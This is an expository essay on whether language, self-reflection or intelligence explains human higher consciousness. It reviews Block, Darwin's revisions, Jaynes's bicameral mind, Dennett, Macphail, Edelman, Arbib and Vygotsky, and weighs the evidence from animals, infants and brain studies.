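# Language, self-reflection and intelligence as explanations of human consciousness

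## What higher consciousness means and where the question comes from

Higher consciousness is a loose name for the awareness that human beings have of their own minds. People remember last summer as part of their own lives, plan years ahead, and notice when their own thoughts are unfair. Many other animals see, hear and probably feel pain, but it is far less certain whether any of them reflect on these experiences. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what produced the difference. Some credit language, some a brain process that represents itself, and some greater intelligence alone, while others hold that consciousness depends on none of these.

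Part of the disagreement is about the word "consciousness". The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because it lumps together several different things. These usually occur together in human life, so they are easy to confuse, but an explanation of one may explain nothing about the others.

### A toothache in a dog, a one-year-old and an adult

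Suppose each of them has an infected tooth. The dog whimpers when a hand comes near its jaw. If the tooth hurts the dog, the dog has phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Block conceded that he could not define this without circularity. One can only offer rough synonyms, such as "experience", and point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Pain is a useful example because the word already implies feeling, so tooth decay that nobody feels is damage but not pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain had defined pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) started from that wording.

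The dog also leaves a hard biscuit and takes soft meat. Information about the sore tooth is now guiding a choice, which makes that information access conscious. Block defined a mental content as access conscious when it is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, though he made speech optional so that animals such as chimpanzees could qualify. A reflex does not meet this definition, so a dog that only jerks its head away from a touch gives little evidence of access compared with one that changes what it eats for a week.

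Feeling and access normally occur together, but Block argued that they can separate. He described a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. By his account, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Similarly, an adult absorbed in work may notice at noon that a tooth has ached since ten o'clock. The adult may then think, "I have been in pain all morning", which is about the experience rather than the tooth. Block admitted that his example depends on introspection, and a critic can reply that the ache began to hurt only when the adult noticed it.

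Access without feeling is harder to find. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet correctly guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagined a patient who could make such guesses at will and would simply know about the line without any experience of seeing it. No such patient seems to exist, so the example distinguishes the concepts of access and feeling but provides no evidence about actual brains.

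The one-year-old with the toothache cries, pushes the spoon away and puts a fist to its cheek. Most of this resembles what the dog does. Touching its own cheek requires a little self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself as oneself and ranges from a sense of one's body to a concept of "I". A dog pawing its muzzle shows the same degree of self-consciousness. The usual test for the upper end of that range uses a mirror. Experimenters paint coloured spots on the forehead and ears of an anaesthetised primate and watch what it does when it wakes and sees its reflection. Chimpanzees between 7 and 15 years old usually try to wipe the spots off. Monkeys do not, and human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year, so the one-year-old would probably fail.

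Block used the word self-consciousness only for having and using a concept of the self. He accepted that the mirror test may measure only an understanding of mirrors. He also wrote that even if dogs have no self-consciousness, "no one should deny" that they feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, the most basic forms of self-awareness are probably very common among animals, while awareness of oneself as a character in a continuing story may be uniquely human.

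The adult can judge how sure they are about which tooth hurts, and answer "upper left, I think, but it could be the one beside it". Neither the child nor the dog obviously makes such judgments, which belong to metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own mental processes. The adult also knows that this is pain, that it has spoiled the morning, and that dread of the dentist is making it worse. This is higher-order consciousness, awareness of one's own mental states. *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, by Fitch, Allen and Roskies, classifies awareness of signals from inside the body as first-order, like awareness of a tree. Feeling the tooth throb is therefore first-order, and only awareness of the pain as a state of one's own mind is higher-order. "Higher" here means that one mental state is about another. Whether humans also rank higher on some single scale of consciousness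 is a separate dispute.

Metacognition can occur without higher-order consciousness, at least in machines. Block, borrowing an example from the philosopher Georges Rey, noted that ordinary laptops scan their own internal states, yet nobody thinks they are conscious. An animal that hesitates over a hard choice might likewise track its own uncertainty without being aware of doing so.

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many situations, measured by what a creature does. This definition does not assume that an intelligent creature has experiences or reflects on itself. The adult who traces the pain to an abscess, takes a painkiller and books an appointment outperforms the dog, and an observer can measure the difference without deciding what either of them feels. Block thought that a robot could in principle carry out the same computations as a person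 and have no experience, though he called the idea very controversial. If the definition included self-reflection, the claim that intelligence produced self-reflection would be true by definition and nobody could test it.

### Three meanings of "language raised human consciousness"

People who say that language raised human consciousness may mean that language created experience. If so, nobody felt anything before there were words, and a dog or a one-year-old with a bad tooth feels no pain. This claim has the most to explain, because every sign of pain in a creature without language needs another explanation. Its defenders can answer that behaviour shows at most access, meaning that the creature can use information to guide what it does. But access may still be evidence of feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to fever and influenza. A person can have either without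 the other, but a fever is still a reason to suspect influenza. Similarly, if the dog eats only soft food for a week, that is some evidence that it hurts, though far from proof.

A more modest claim is that language added awareness of one's own mind. On this view, the dog's tooth hurts much as an adult's does, but the dog doesn't know that it is in pain. Language might supply that knowledge through words such as "pain" and "I", or through sentences that put one thought inside another ("I think I am exaggerating this"). Fitch and colleagues call it "arguable" whether human self-awareness depends on language. They add that some writers have argued that animals are not self-conscious because they lack sophisticated mental representations, and that several researchers now look for self-consciousness in less demanding abilities.

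It is also possible that language changed only what humans are conscious of. French sounds different to someone who has learned it, because what a sound means to a listener affects what it is like to hear it, but the listener has not acquired a new kind of consciousness. Block gives another case that fits even better, because words change the experience. Visitors to what looks like a town in the Old West are told that the buildings are film-set fronts, and the buildings may then look different to them. An adult may likewise feel the same tooth differently after hearing the word "abscess" from a dentist. On this account, humans know a great deal about their pains, and their memories and plans are full of dates, names and promises, but the dog may be conscious in every sense that they are.

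The last two claims overlap because one's own mind is one more thing to be conscious of, and a child who learns the word "remember" gains a new topic. They differ on whether a creature without language could represent its own mental states at all. If it could, and language only gave it more to say and think about them, then language enriched higher-order consciousness without producing it.

### Darwin's suggestion

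Charles Darwin (1871) proposed a causal link between language, intelligence and self-consciousness in *The Descent of Man*. He did so while summarizing two chapters that compare human and animal minds, where he concludes that the difference between them, though great, is one of degree, not of kind. Other writers had claimed that only humans possess certain powers, such as self-consciousness and abstraction. Darwin replied that if this is true, these powers may well be "the incidental results of other highly-advanced intellectual faculties", which are in turn mainly the result of using a highly developed language.

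The word "incidental" suggests that self-consciousness may have had no use of its own for natural selection to favour, and may have arisen along with abilities that were useful.

Darwin revised the sentence for the second edition of *The Descent of Man*, which appeared in 1874.

| | First edition (1871) | Second edition (1874) |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "If it be maintained" | "If it could be proved" |
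| Darwin's opinion of it | none stated | "which seems extremely doubtful" |
| The powers in question | "self-consciousness, abstraction, &c." | "the formation of general concepts, self-consciousness, &c." |
| Strength of the suggestion | "it may well be" | "it is not improbable" |
| What the powers are | "the incidental results" | "merely the incidental results" |
| Their remote cause | "a highly developed language" | "a perfect language" |

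Darwin keeps the chain of causes in the second edition, but he now doubts that only humans have the faculties it is meant to explain. "A perfect language" seems a stricter requirement than before, but Darwin had already used the phrase in an earlier chapter of the 1871 text. He wrote there that such faculties could not have developed fully until the mind had reached a high standard, which implied "the use of a perfect language". The second edition omits that sentence from the corresponding discussion, where Darwin argues that self-consciousness and the higher forms of abstraction could have evolved as simpler faculties developed and combined. Overall, the second edition gives language a smaller role than its summary suggests.

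Darwin held that some early ancestor must have had greater mental powers than any living ape before even the crudest speech was possible. He thought speech then developed the mind further by making long trains of thought possible, much as figures and algebra make long calculations possible. Intelligence therefore comes both before and after language in his account, so supporters of either explanation can quote him. He did not discuss whether a creature that reached the same intellect by some other route would also become self-conscious. His wording suggests that it would, since it makes the intellectual faculties the immediate cause of self-consciousness.

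Darwin also shifted what he meant by self-consciousness. He admitted that no animal has it if the word means reflecting on life and death, or on where one comes from. But he asked how anyone could be sure that an old dog never reflects on its past pleasures in the chase, which would be "a form of self-consciousness". His evidence was that dogs have good memories and seem to dream, which shows imagination at best. He also repeated a remark by the German writer Ludwig Büchner that an Aboriginal Australian woman with few abstract words could hardly reflect on her own existence. The remark expressed a prejudice of the period, and neither man tested it.

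In both editions, Darwin asks at what age an infant becomes self-conscious and reflects on its own existence. "We cannot answer", he wrote, and he said the same of the scale of animals. He was partly responding to critics who objected that nobody could say where in the animal kingdom such powers begin. Nobody can name the day they begin in a child either, yet every normal child acquires them by small steps. Darwin had watched this development in one of his sons, in whom one part of intelligence came before language. He kept a daily record and noted that at about eleven months, before the boy could speak a single word, he connected objects and sounds much faster than the cleverest dogs Darwin had known.

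### The four positions and the evidence between them

The explanations now on offer divide as follows:

- Language made the difference, either by creating experience or by adding awareness of one's own mind to a simpler animal awareness, as in the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's division between primary and higher-order consciousness.
- A self-referring loop made the difference, that is, a feedback process in which the brain represents its own states and those representations change the states they represent.
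- Greater intelligence alone made the difference, and language matters only so far as it improves learning, reasoning and problem-solving.
- Consciousness is separate from all of these, so a creature could gain in any of them without becoming more conscious.

The most useful evidence comes from dissociations, cases in which one capacity is present without the other. Animals vary in intelligence but have no human language. Young children develop language and self-reflection over the same few years, and which comes first is informative. Some adults have lost language or grew up without it, and others report little or no inner speech, or silent talking to themselves. A clear case of someone reflecting on their own thoughts without language would refute the claim that such reflection always requires language, though language could still have helped the capacity evolve. AI language models have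 the opposite combination, fluent language without an animal's body or history.

Higher consciousness is difficult to measure. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, regards verbal report as the gold standard and distrusts "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". Relying on verbal report biases the study of whether language explains higher consciousness, because a test that only speakers can pass will detect higher consciousness only in speakers, whether or not language helped produce it.

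Researchers have partial substitutes for verbal reports. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. The experimenters then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, which makes people report seeing first one image and then the other. The monkeys pressed and released the button in the same alternating way, and brain recordings showed similar activity behind the switching in both species. This is good evidence about what the monkeys see, but it is not yet evidence that they know they are seeing, because the button stands for "face" and not for "I see a face". AI language models present the opposite problem. They learned to write from human descriptions of experience, so they can describe a toothache convincingly even though they have no teeth.

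## The view that language created consciousness itself

Julian Jaynes, Daniel Dennett and Euan Macphail each argued that human consciousness began with language. They did not all mean the same thing by consciousness. Macphail's account bears most directly on whether the dog and the one-year-old feel their toothache.

### Jaynes's inner space

Jaynes, an American psychologist, published his theory in 1976 in *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*. He restated it more briefly in a 1983 lecture, *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, which he began by explaining what consciousness is not. People walk, talk and learn to toss coins from hand to hand without being conscious of how they do it. In 1901 Karl Marbe, a graduate student at Würzburg, asked his professors, who were experienced in introspection, to say which of two identical-looking weights was heavier.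 They were conscious of the weights and the task, but found nothing in their minds that corresponded to the judgment itself. Jaynes inferred that perceiving, learning and even reasoning do not require consciousness, so people could once have spoken and solved problems without being conscious. This goes far beyond Marbe's result, which shows only that one part of a judgment escapes notice, since the professors were awake and could feel the weights.

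Jaynes used "consciousness" to mean the inner world of "imaginings and memories and thoughts". Its main feature is mind-space, the imaginary room in which people seem to look at their thoughts. An imagined self, which he called the analog "I", does the looking, as when someone remembers a swim and sees themselves in the water from above. People also fit events into a story with a before and an after, which he called narratization. Jaynes's concept is closest to higher-order consciousness, with memory of one's own life added. He deliberately left out seeing and hearing because, he said, if perception were enough, white blood cells would be conscious too, since they detect bacteria.

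Jaynes thought metaphors built this inner world. Suppose someone long ago solved a problem, had no word for what had just happened, and borrowed one from the physical world, saying, "I see the solution." Jaynes called the thing that needs a description the metaphrand (here, solving the problem) and the borrowed term the metaphier (here, seeing). Seeing has its own associations, above all that it happens in a space. These carry over to problem-solving, and after enough repetition people find they have a mental space, with some thoughts at the back of it and others out of reach. Because physical seeing requires someone to do it, an "I" without a body seems to do the seeing in this mental space.

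If language came before consciousness, the origin of consciousness is a question for history rather than biology. Jaynes thought language was at most 50,000 years old, and he looked for signs of an inner world in early writing. He relied most on the *Iliad*, because hieroglyphic and cuneiform texts are hard to translate where they touch on psychology. In the poem's oldest parts, he said, nobody introspects, reminisces or sits down to make a decision. When a hero faces an important choice, a god speaks and the hero obeys. Jaynes thought these voices were real hallucinations that occurred when habit could not settle what to do. He called this mentality the bicameral mind, after a two-chamber legislature, because one part of the mind gave orders and the other followed them. He thought neither part was conscious. He suggested that the right half of the brain might have been speaking to the left,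 but he did not think the theory depended on this.

Jaynes argued that consciousness replaced the hallucinated voices between 1400 and 600 BC. Overpopulation, mass migration and disasters such as the eruption of Thera disrupted the old societies. Writing also weakened the voices, because people can turn away from a text, unlike a hallucination. Mesopotamian images from the start of this period show kings begging before the empty thrones of gods, and the speaker of one poem laments, "My god has forsaken me and disappeared." People turned to lots, omens and astrology to learn what to do. By 600 BC the Athenian Solon was writing about the mind much as a modern person might. Jaynes found the same change in the Hebrew Bible. The shepherd Amos, in about 800 BC, bursts out with the words of Yahweh, while the author of Ecclesiastes, some six centuries later, sees things "in my heart" and describes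 time as a row of seasons.

These texts are good evidence that people changed how they wrote about decisions, but weaker evidence of how they thought. Amos is prophecy and Ecclesiastes is a meditation on life, so the contrast may reflect genre. The *Iliad* also contains long speeches by Nestor and Achilles that do not fit the theory, and Jaynes listed them as exceptions in a poem with many later additions. Unless scholars can date such passages independently of the theory, no verse could count against it. Yet Jaynes wanted a theory that evidence could refute, and he rejected a weaker version, in which consciousness arose soon after language and existed for a time alongside the voices, because it was "almost unfalsifiable". He admitted that the weaker version would explain advanced early cultures such as Sumer more easily.

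### Talking to oneself

In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986), the philosopher Daniel Dennett kept the idea that consciousness is partly a product of culture but gave up much of Jaynes's history. He was ready to discard the claims about hallucinations and the two halves of the brain. The important point for him was that human brains could have changed their "software", the way they organise information, without changing their anatomy, and that this happened after language appeared.

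Dennett set out his own theory in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and summarised it in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993). He argued that the brain contains many specialist circuits that work at the same time, and that there is no central place where an inner viewer watches the results. Humans inherited these circuits from animals, which needed them for ducking, grasping, recognising faces and picking berries. But human thought often seems to proceed one step at a time, and Dennett attributed this to a virtual machine. In computing, a virtual machine is a program that makes one kind of machine behave like another. In the brain, the program is a set of habits of thought. People discover some of these habits themselves and learn many from their culture, mostly through language.

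*Consciousness Explained* includes a story about how one such habit could have begun. Early humans ask one another for help and answer almost automatically. One day somebody asks a question when nobody else is near, hears it, and answers it. One part of the speaker's brain had the answer but no internal connection to the part that needed it, so the information went out through the mouth and back in through the ear. With practice, the speaker can do this silently, using inner speech. This route then works like a new connection within the brain, and because words come one after another, it also puts the brain's parallel activity into a sequence.

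In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) called this thought experiment central. He offered it to show that language could change which parts of a brain influence one another, but it is not evidence that the events it describes happened. He linked this to consciousness by defining a content as conscious if it achieves "cerebral celebrity", meaning that it lasts long enough, and uses enough of the brain's resources, to affect memory and behaviour. Dennett argued that people are not born with all the connections this requires and that talking to oneself helps to build them.

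Dennett described a snake hunting a mouse to show what a brain without them might be like. The snake strikes by sight or by sensing heat. It then finds the mouse by smell alone, even if the mouse has died in front of its eyes, and finds the head by touch. Dennett asked whether the snake itself has access to the mouse, or only its parts do. The example is good evidence that the senses do not automatically work together, but not that language joins them. Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025), notes that infants must learn which face goes with which voice, and that animals must also connect one sense with another. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, likewise suggests that a normal brain could put its activity in order without language.

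Dennett's statements about animals shifted over the years. In 1969 he distinguished the awareness of language users from a simpler kind, responding suitably to information, which he later said is "enjoyed" equally by anteaters, ants and automatic doors. In an encyclopedia entry from the early 1980s he still called both kinds consciousness, though he considered them "two quite different phenomena". By 1994 he was writing of the "so-called consciousness" of creatures without language and denying that there is obviously something it is like to be a python. In 2018, according to Rosenthal, he stressed the lack of evidence for conscious states in animals, since an animal that has learned to press a button may be responding to a state that is not conscious. Rosenthal takes Dennett's theory to imply that animals are probably never in conscious states, which is a firmer position than Dennett took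 in some of his own remarks.

### Whether pain needs a self

Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, applied this view to feelings such as pain. *The Evolution of Consciousness* (Macphail, 1998) proposes that the developing capacity for language allows infants to create a self, and that a self may be a precondition for consciousness. *The pleasure principle and beyond* (Times Higher Education, 1999), a review of the book, describes his reasoning. People believe that animals feel pain because the animals behave like people in pain, but an actor could behave the same way and feel nothing. Macphail also could not find a function for feeling. A reflex protects the body faster than a felt pain followed by a decision, and blindsight suggests that taking in information does not require experience. He concluded that natural selection could not account for feeling, and looked for its origin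 in something unique to humans.

The example of the actor is weaker than it seems, because an actor can also say "my tooth hurts", and the same reasoning would make every other person's pain doubtful. Actors also have a reason to pretend, but a dog that avoids hard food for a week does not. Reflexes explain why an animal pulls away but not why it favours a sore leg for days. Macphail could answer that unconscious learning explains the limp. If it does, pain in animals is unproven, but he still needs an independent reason to think it is absent.

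That reason has to be the lack of a self. Pain requires a self in the sense that every pain is somebody's, but an animal can be that somebody without any words. Language matters only if "self" means an idea of oneself, such as the thought "I am the one who is in pain", and it is not at all obvious that pain requires that idea. *Who needs consciousness*, a paper on animal welfare, maintains that an organism could feel violent pain "without doing anything cognitive". This is a claim about what is possible, not an experimental finding, but Macphail's theory requires it to be false. According to Times Higher Education, Macphail reached this step only in his closing pages, as speculation.

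Macphail knew that people might use the theory to excuse cruelty to animals and infants. Carruthers offers a way to avoid that result in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, where he argues that a creature can suffer even if there is nothing it is like to be that creature. Animals might therefore deserve sympathy whether or not they have phenomenal consciousness. But suffering in this sense doesn't require the felt pain that most people have in mind when they say that a dog's tooth hurts.

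### Consciousness and the concept of it

*Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* (Block, 1977), a review of Jaynes's book for the *Boston Globe*, called its central claim absurd. Block pointed out that chimpanzees plan and deceive. One joined two sticks to reach a banana, and others have filled their mouths with water and coaxed a disliked keeper close enough to spit at. He also cited the *Iliad*, in which Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles to scare the Trojans. These examples refute Jaynes only if consciousness means planning and deceiving, but Jaynes thought people could solve problems without consciousness.

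Block's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the ancients may have thought much as people do now but held a false theory of the mind, in which the gods made their decisions. In that case the texts record a change in people's theory of the mind, which Jaynes mistook for a change in the mind itself. Dennett summarized the objection as the claim that people were conscious before they had the concept of consciousness, just as there was gravity before Newton had the concept of it. Block allowed that a theory can affect the mind it describes. People who thought of themselves as tools of the gods may have been less introspective, and Freud's ideas seem to have made later generations more so.

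Dennett replied that some things cannot exist before people have certain concepts. Lions kill wildebeest but do nothing wrong, because right and wrong exist only among creatures that have those concepts. Baseball and money did not exist before people had concepts of them. Perhaps consciousness is like this too, and "you can't have consciousness until you have the concept of consciousness". In *Get Real*, Dennett admitted that he had deliberately overstated the point. He now said that consciousness depends on a family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness. Acquiring a concept gives a creature new abilities, perhaps by connecting parts of the brain that were not connected before.

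In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block asked which kind of consciousness culture could have created. He argued that culture did not create experience, even if it can change it, just as wearing high heels for years changes people's feet but culture did not create feet. He rejected the idea that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, first experienced eating or smelling when she began to learn language at seven. Culture could not have created access consciousness either, since dogs have it. Even awareness of one's own states seemed to him too basic, since any child who can think "Carry me, my leg hurts" already has some. He accepted that culture is clearly necessary for thinking of oneself as, for example, the chairman of a department, but considered this obvious.

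Dennett replied that Block had assumed the point in dispute, that experience could stay the same while access to it changed. Dennett thought the two were not distinct, so someone who grew up in complete isolation, without language, might see and hear very differently from other people.

Dennett's comparison of consciousness to money works fairly well for reflection but badly for pain. People need some grasp of what thoughts and unfairness are to notice that a thought was unfair, so acquiring those concepts makes a new kind of mental event possible. But a tooth can hurt even if nobody regards the ache as pain, whereas a banknote is only paper unless people regard it as money. To include pain, Dennett would have to show that pain consists in wide influence over the brain and that such influence requires concepts learned through culture. The second claim is doubtful even if the first is true,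 because a sore tooth has a good deal of influence on a dog's brain even though dogs have no language. It affects what the dog eats and whom it lets near its jaw.

Jaynes may have accepted that people felt no pain before they had consciousness. Block reports that when the philosopher W. V. Quine asked Jaynes what it was like to be a person then, Jaynes said it was no different from being a table or a chair. That would mean the wounded at Troy felt nothing. Neither his definition of consciousness as an inner space nor his evidence from texts requires this conclusion.

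### Churchland's doubts

The philosopher Patricia Churchland (1983) had already complained in *Consciousness* that people who linked consciousness to language seldom explained the link. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, whom she cites, held that language makes consciousness possible, but she thought this only restated what needed explaining. She also rejected attempts to settle the matter by definition. Physicists once treated Euclid's geometry as part of the meaning of "space", but Einstein still showed that space does not always obey it.

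Churchland's own argument starts from what children can do before they speak. If they could not already represent the world, learning a language would be "sheer magic". Dogs that herd sheep must represent a good deal as well. And if a monkey can keep track of who is who in its group, Churchland saw nothing remarkable in supposing it can also represent itself, for example as grooming itself. A chimpanzee may never reflect on the evils of self-indulgence, but Churchland thought this difference from humans was one of degree.

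This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that all representation needs words. It is a weaker reply to the claim about reflection, because a monkey that represents itself as grooming is representing its body, not its thoughts. It also leaves open whether representing something involves feeling anything. Churchland claimed only that the evidence so far did not support the special link, not that she had refuted it. Dennett's story about self-directed speech partly answers her complaint, since it at least describes a mechanism.

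### Animals, infants and adults who lose language

The three theories make different predictions:

| | Animals | Infants before speech | Adults who lose language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaynes | They perceive and learn but have no inner space | The same, until they learn to talk about minds | The inner space may remain once metaphors have built it |
| Dennett | They lack much of the access that makes contents conscious | Probably much like animals | Connections that self-talk built may remain |
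| Macphail | They may feel nothing | They may feel nothing until a self forms | Feeling continues if the self survives |

Jaynes's prediction about animals is the mildest. In the Julian Jaynes Society's *Animal Minds?*, the anthropologist Brian McVeigh accepts that animals have complex minds and emotions. He denies only that they can dwell on past or possible events in an imagined inner space. Macphail's prediction is hardest to accept when applied to infants, because it implies that a newborn's screams may express nothing.

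Adults who lose language are a poor test of all three theories. Churchland mentions patients with damage to the left half of the brain who cannot speak but certainly seem to be conscious. They are evidence against the idea that consciousness needs language at every moment, but consciousness could still have needed language to develop. A person who never had a language would be a better test.

Animals can provide one too, at least for vision. Rosenthal, who holds that a state is conscious only if the creature has a thought about being in it, describes an experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) on three macaques. Surgeons had removed the monkeys' left visual cortex, which left them with blindsight on the right side. The monkeys touched a screen to show where a stimulus had appeared, and on some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant "nothing appeared". When the stimulus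 was on the blind side, they chose "nothing" whenever they could, but they often located it correctly when they didn't have that option. They never chose "nothing" for stimuli on the healthy side. People with blindsight behave in much the same way and say they see on only one side.

Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw consciously on the healthy side. A defender of Dennett could reply that the two sides differ only in how much the information affects the rest of the brain. But Dennett says consciousness consists in that influence, so the monkeys would have at least some consciousness without language.

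## The view that language added a higher level to animal awareness

If the macaques in Cowey and Stoerig's experiment saw consciously on their healthy side, language did not create experience. On the more moderate view, language gave humans awareness of experiences they already had. In *The interaction between language and consciousness*, Aubinet, Gosseries and Majerus expect most people to accept that consciousness can exist without language, since emotions and sensations do not seem to need words. It is harder to explain how words could make anyone aware of their own mind, and supporters of the view have proposed several different mechanisms.

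### Edelman's two sets of circuits

Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies and later turned to the brain, thought consciousness arose in two steps. In *A theory of consciousness*, a 2005 interview, he dated the first to roughly 225 or 250 million years ago, around when birds and mammals began to diverge from reptiles. Circuits between the cortex and the thalamus, a small structure that relays signals from every sense except smell, became more numerous and varied. Areas towards the back of the brain, which sort what an animal sees and hears, could then exchange signals with areas nearer the front, which store memories of what was good or bad for the animal. Edelman called this exchange reentry. Many signals travel in both directions at once, and none serves to correct an error, as the single returning signal does in simple feedback.

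Suppose the dog with the toothache sees a hard biscuit. Some areas of its brain sort the shape as a biscuit, while its memory associates biscuits with the pain that followed the last one. Reentry joins the two, so the biscuit already looks unpleasant. Edelman (1992), in *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, claimed that an animal without these connections could still sort what it perceived and even form concepts, but could not link the events it perceived. He called the linked scene primary consciousness, or the "remembered present", and compared it to a flashlight that lights up only one spot in a dark room. The dog's past affects how the biscuit looks now, but the dog cannot think about a particular day in the past.

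The second step came perhaps two million years ago, when further two-way circuits connected these perceptual systems to areas for concepts and language. A creature could now supply its own input with what Edelman called tokens, the equivalents of words. The dog needs a biscuit, or some reminder of one, to set off its memory, but a person can think "biscuit" or "yesterday" without either. Edelman described this as an escape from "the prison of the remembered present". With enough tokens, including some for the self and its acts, a creature can connect itself with a past and an imagined future, and can be conscious of being conscious.

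Edelman did not think that higher-order consciousness began with language. "It didn't originate from language at all," he told an interviewer. He thought people invented language perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, after the new circuits and other changes, such as a lower larynx, had made it possible. He said chimpanzees have higher-order consciousness, though not like that of humans, because they attach meanings to objects but have no syntax, the rules for combining words. In *Wider than the sky The phenomenal gift of consciousness*, a review of one of Edelman's later books, Zeman (2004) likewise describes the link with language as close but not exclusive. Edelman seems to have held that symbols brought a limited awareness of self and that grammar greatly extended it, so he only partly supported the view that language added a higher level to animal awareness.

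His account also does not explain how some symbols came to stand for mental states. The second set of circuits may explain how a creature can use a symbol when the thing it stands for is absent. But tokens for food, rivals and rivers only give the creature more to think about in the outside world. To become aware of its own mind, it needs tokens for seeing, wanting and remembering.

Dreams suggest that language alone is not enough for self-reflection. Baird, Castelnovo and colleagues (2018), in *Frequent lucid dreaming associated with increased functional connectivity*, point out that language continues in ordinary dreams, although dreamers plan poorly and reflect little on their own state. In a lucid dream, the sleeper realises they are dreaming and regains some of these abilities. The researchers speculate that this depends on a network linking the front of the brain with areas that overlap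 those involved in processing meaning. Dreamers also have poor working memory, which may prevent language from functioning as it usually does. Because dreamers who speak learned language while awake, dreams cannot show whether self-awareness needed language to develop.

Zeman suspects that Edelman thought conscious properties had no effects of their own. If so, Edelman's theory implies that natural selection favoured the circuits because they helped animals distinguish things and plan, and that awareness merely came with them. Darwin's word "incidental" would then fit Edelman's theory too.

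### A summary made for other people

Michael Arbib, who studies the brain with computer models, argued in *Co-evolution of human consciousness and language* (2001) that people must summarize what they intend to do before they can communicate in a human way. Two people carrying a table downstairs adjust dozens of muscles, but the one in front only needs to say, "I'm turning left." To say that, the speaker's brain must first reduce a complicated plan to a short summary, which Arbib called a précis of intended activity. He proposed that this précis constitutes consciousness. He also thought that humans may share some "animal awareness" with other species, so his proposal is best understood as an account of what is special about human consciousness.

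Arbib traced language back to the mirror system of monkeys, a set of brain cells that are active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so. An animal that can match its own actions to those of others can begin to understand gestures. In Arbib's theory, hand gestures were a step toward speech.

The précis would explain why people usually know what they are about to do but not how their brains will do it. Marbe's professors, for example, knew which weight was heavier but could not say how they had decided. The précis also makes awareness of one's intentions useful, since other people need to know them. But a summary of a plan need not be conscious, any more than a laptop's scan of its own states is. Arbib therefore needs a reason beyond the précis's necessity for communication to identify it with consciousness.

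### From conversation to inner speech

A summary meant for other people can also be useful to the speaker. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described how children come to talk to themselves, and Fernyhough and Borghi set out his theory in three stages in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*. First, adults and children use speech to guide one another, as when a parent helping with a jigsaw says, "Try the corner first." Later, the child says something similar aloud while working alone, which psychologists call private speech. Finally, the child says it silently. The phrases also get shorter as speech becomes silent, so "try the corner first" may shrink to "corner". When a task is hard or stressful, people may go back to full sentences or start talking aloud again.

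Preschool children with imaginary companions use more private speech than others, which fits Vygotsky's idea that private speech began as conversation, though sociable children might simply be more prone to both. Brain damage complicates his theory, because some patients lose speech aloud but keep inner speech, while others lose inner speech but can still speak aloud. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Geva and Fernyhough, 2019) suggests that the theory can accommodate these cases, because if speech changes a good deal as it becomes silent, it may come to rely on partly different brain mechanisms.

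To explain why people tell themselves things they already know, Fernyhough and Borghi argue that speech can do more than pass on information. Telling a child to "slow down" changes what the child does even if the child already knows it is going too fast, and adults can say the same words to themselves. This makes Vygotsky's theory mainly an account of self-control. A person can tell themselves to try the corner first without noticing their own thoughts.

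The neuroscientist Jeremy Skipper argues in *A voice without a mouth no more* (2022) that language, and above all inner speech, generates and sustains higher-order consciousness. To explain how inner speech leads to self-awareness, he proposes a model in which a core set of speech-production regions first makes a person feel and hear silent words. The words activate related sensory, motor and emotional representations across the brain, mostly unconsciously, and these give the words their emotional tone. The person's response, often more words, keeps the activity going and involves the default mode network, a group of regions active when people remember or think about themselves. Other regions, in the prefrontal cortex, thalamus and brainstem, select a response that suits the context.

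After a quarrel, for example, someone may silently say, "She was unfair," and feel angry again on hearing it. They might reply, "But I started it," and then, "I always make excuses for her." The last sentence is about the person's own habits of thought, so the exchange has reached higher-order consciousness. Skipper's cycle is a self-referring loop that uses words, whereas Douglas Hofstadter attributes consciousness mainly to the loop itself.

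There is good evidence that people in some sense hear their silent words. Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, asked people to silently produce a single speech sound at the exact moment a real one was played. The brain responded less to the real sound, but only when the two sounds matched. The brain apparently predicts how a silent word would sound. This supports the first part of Skipper's cycle, though the experiment tested single speech sounds rather than thoughts about oneself.

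### What brain scans and aphasia show about cause

Skipper supported the model with meta-analyses, which combine many brain-imaging studies to find the regions that are active across them. He took the results to fit the model's prediction that inner speech engages both a speech-production core and a much wider network. These results show where activity tends to occur, but not that words produce self-awareness. Self-awareness may instead lead people to talk to themselves, or some other process may cause both.

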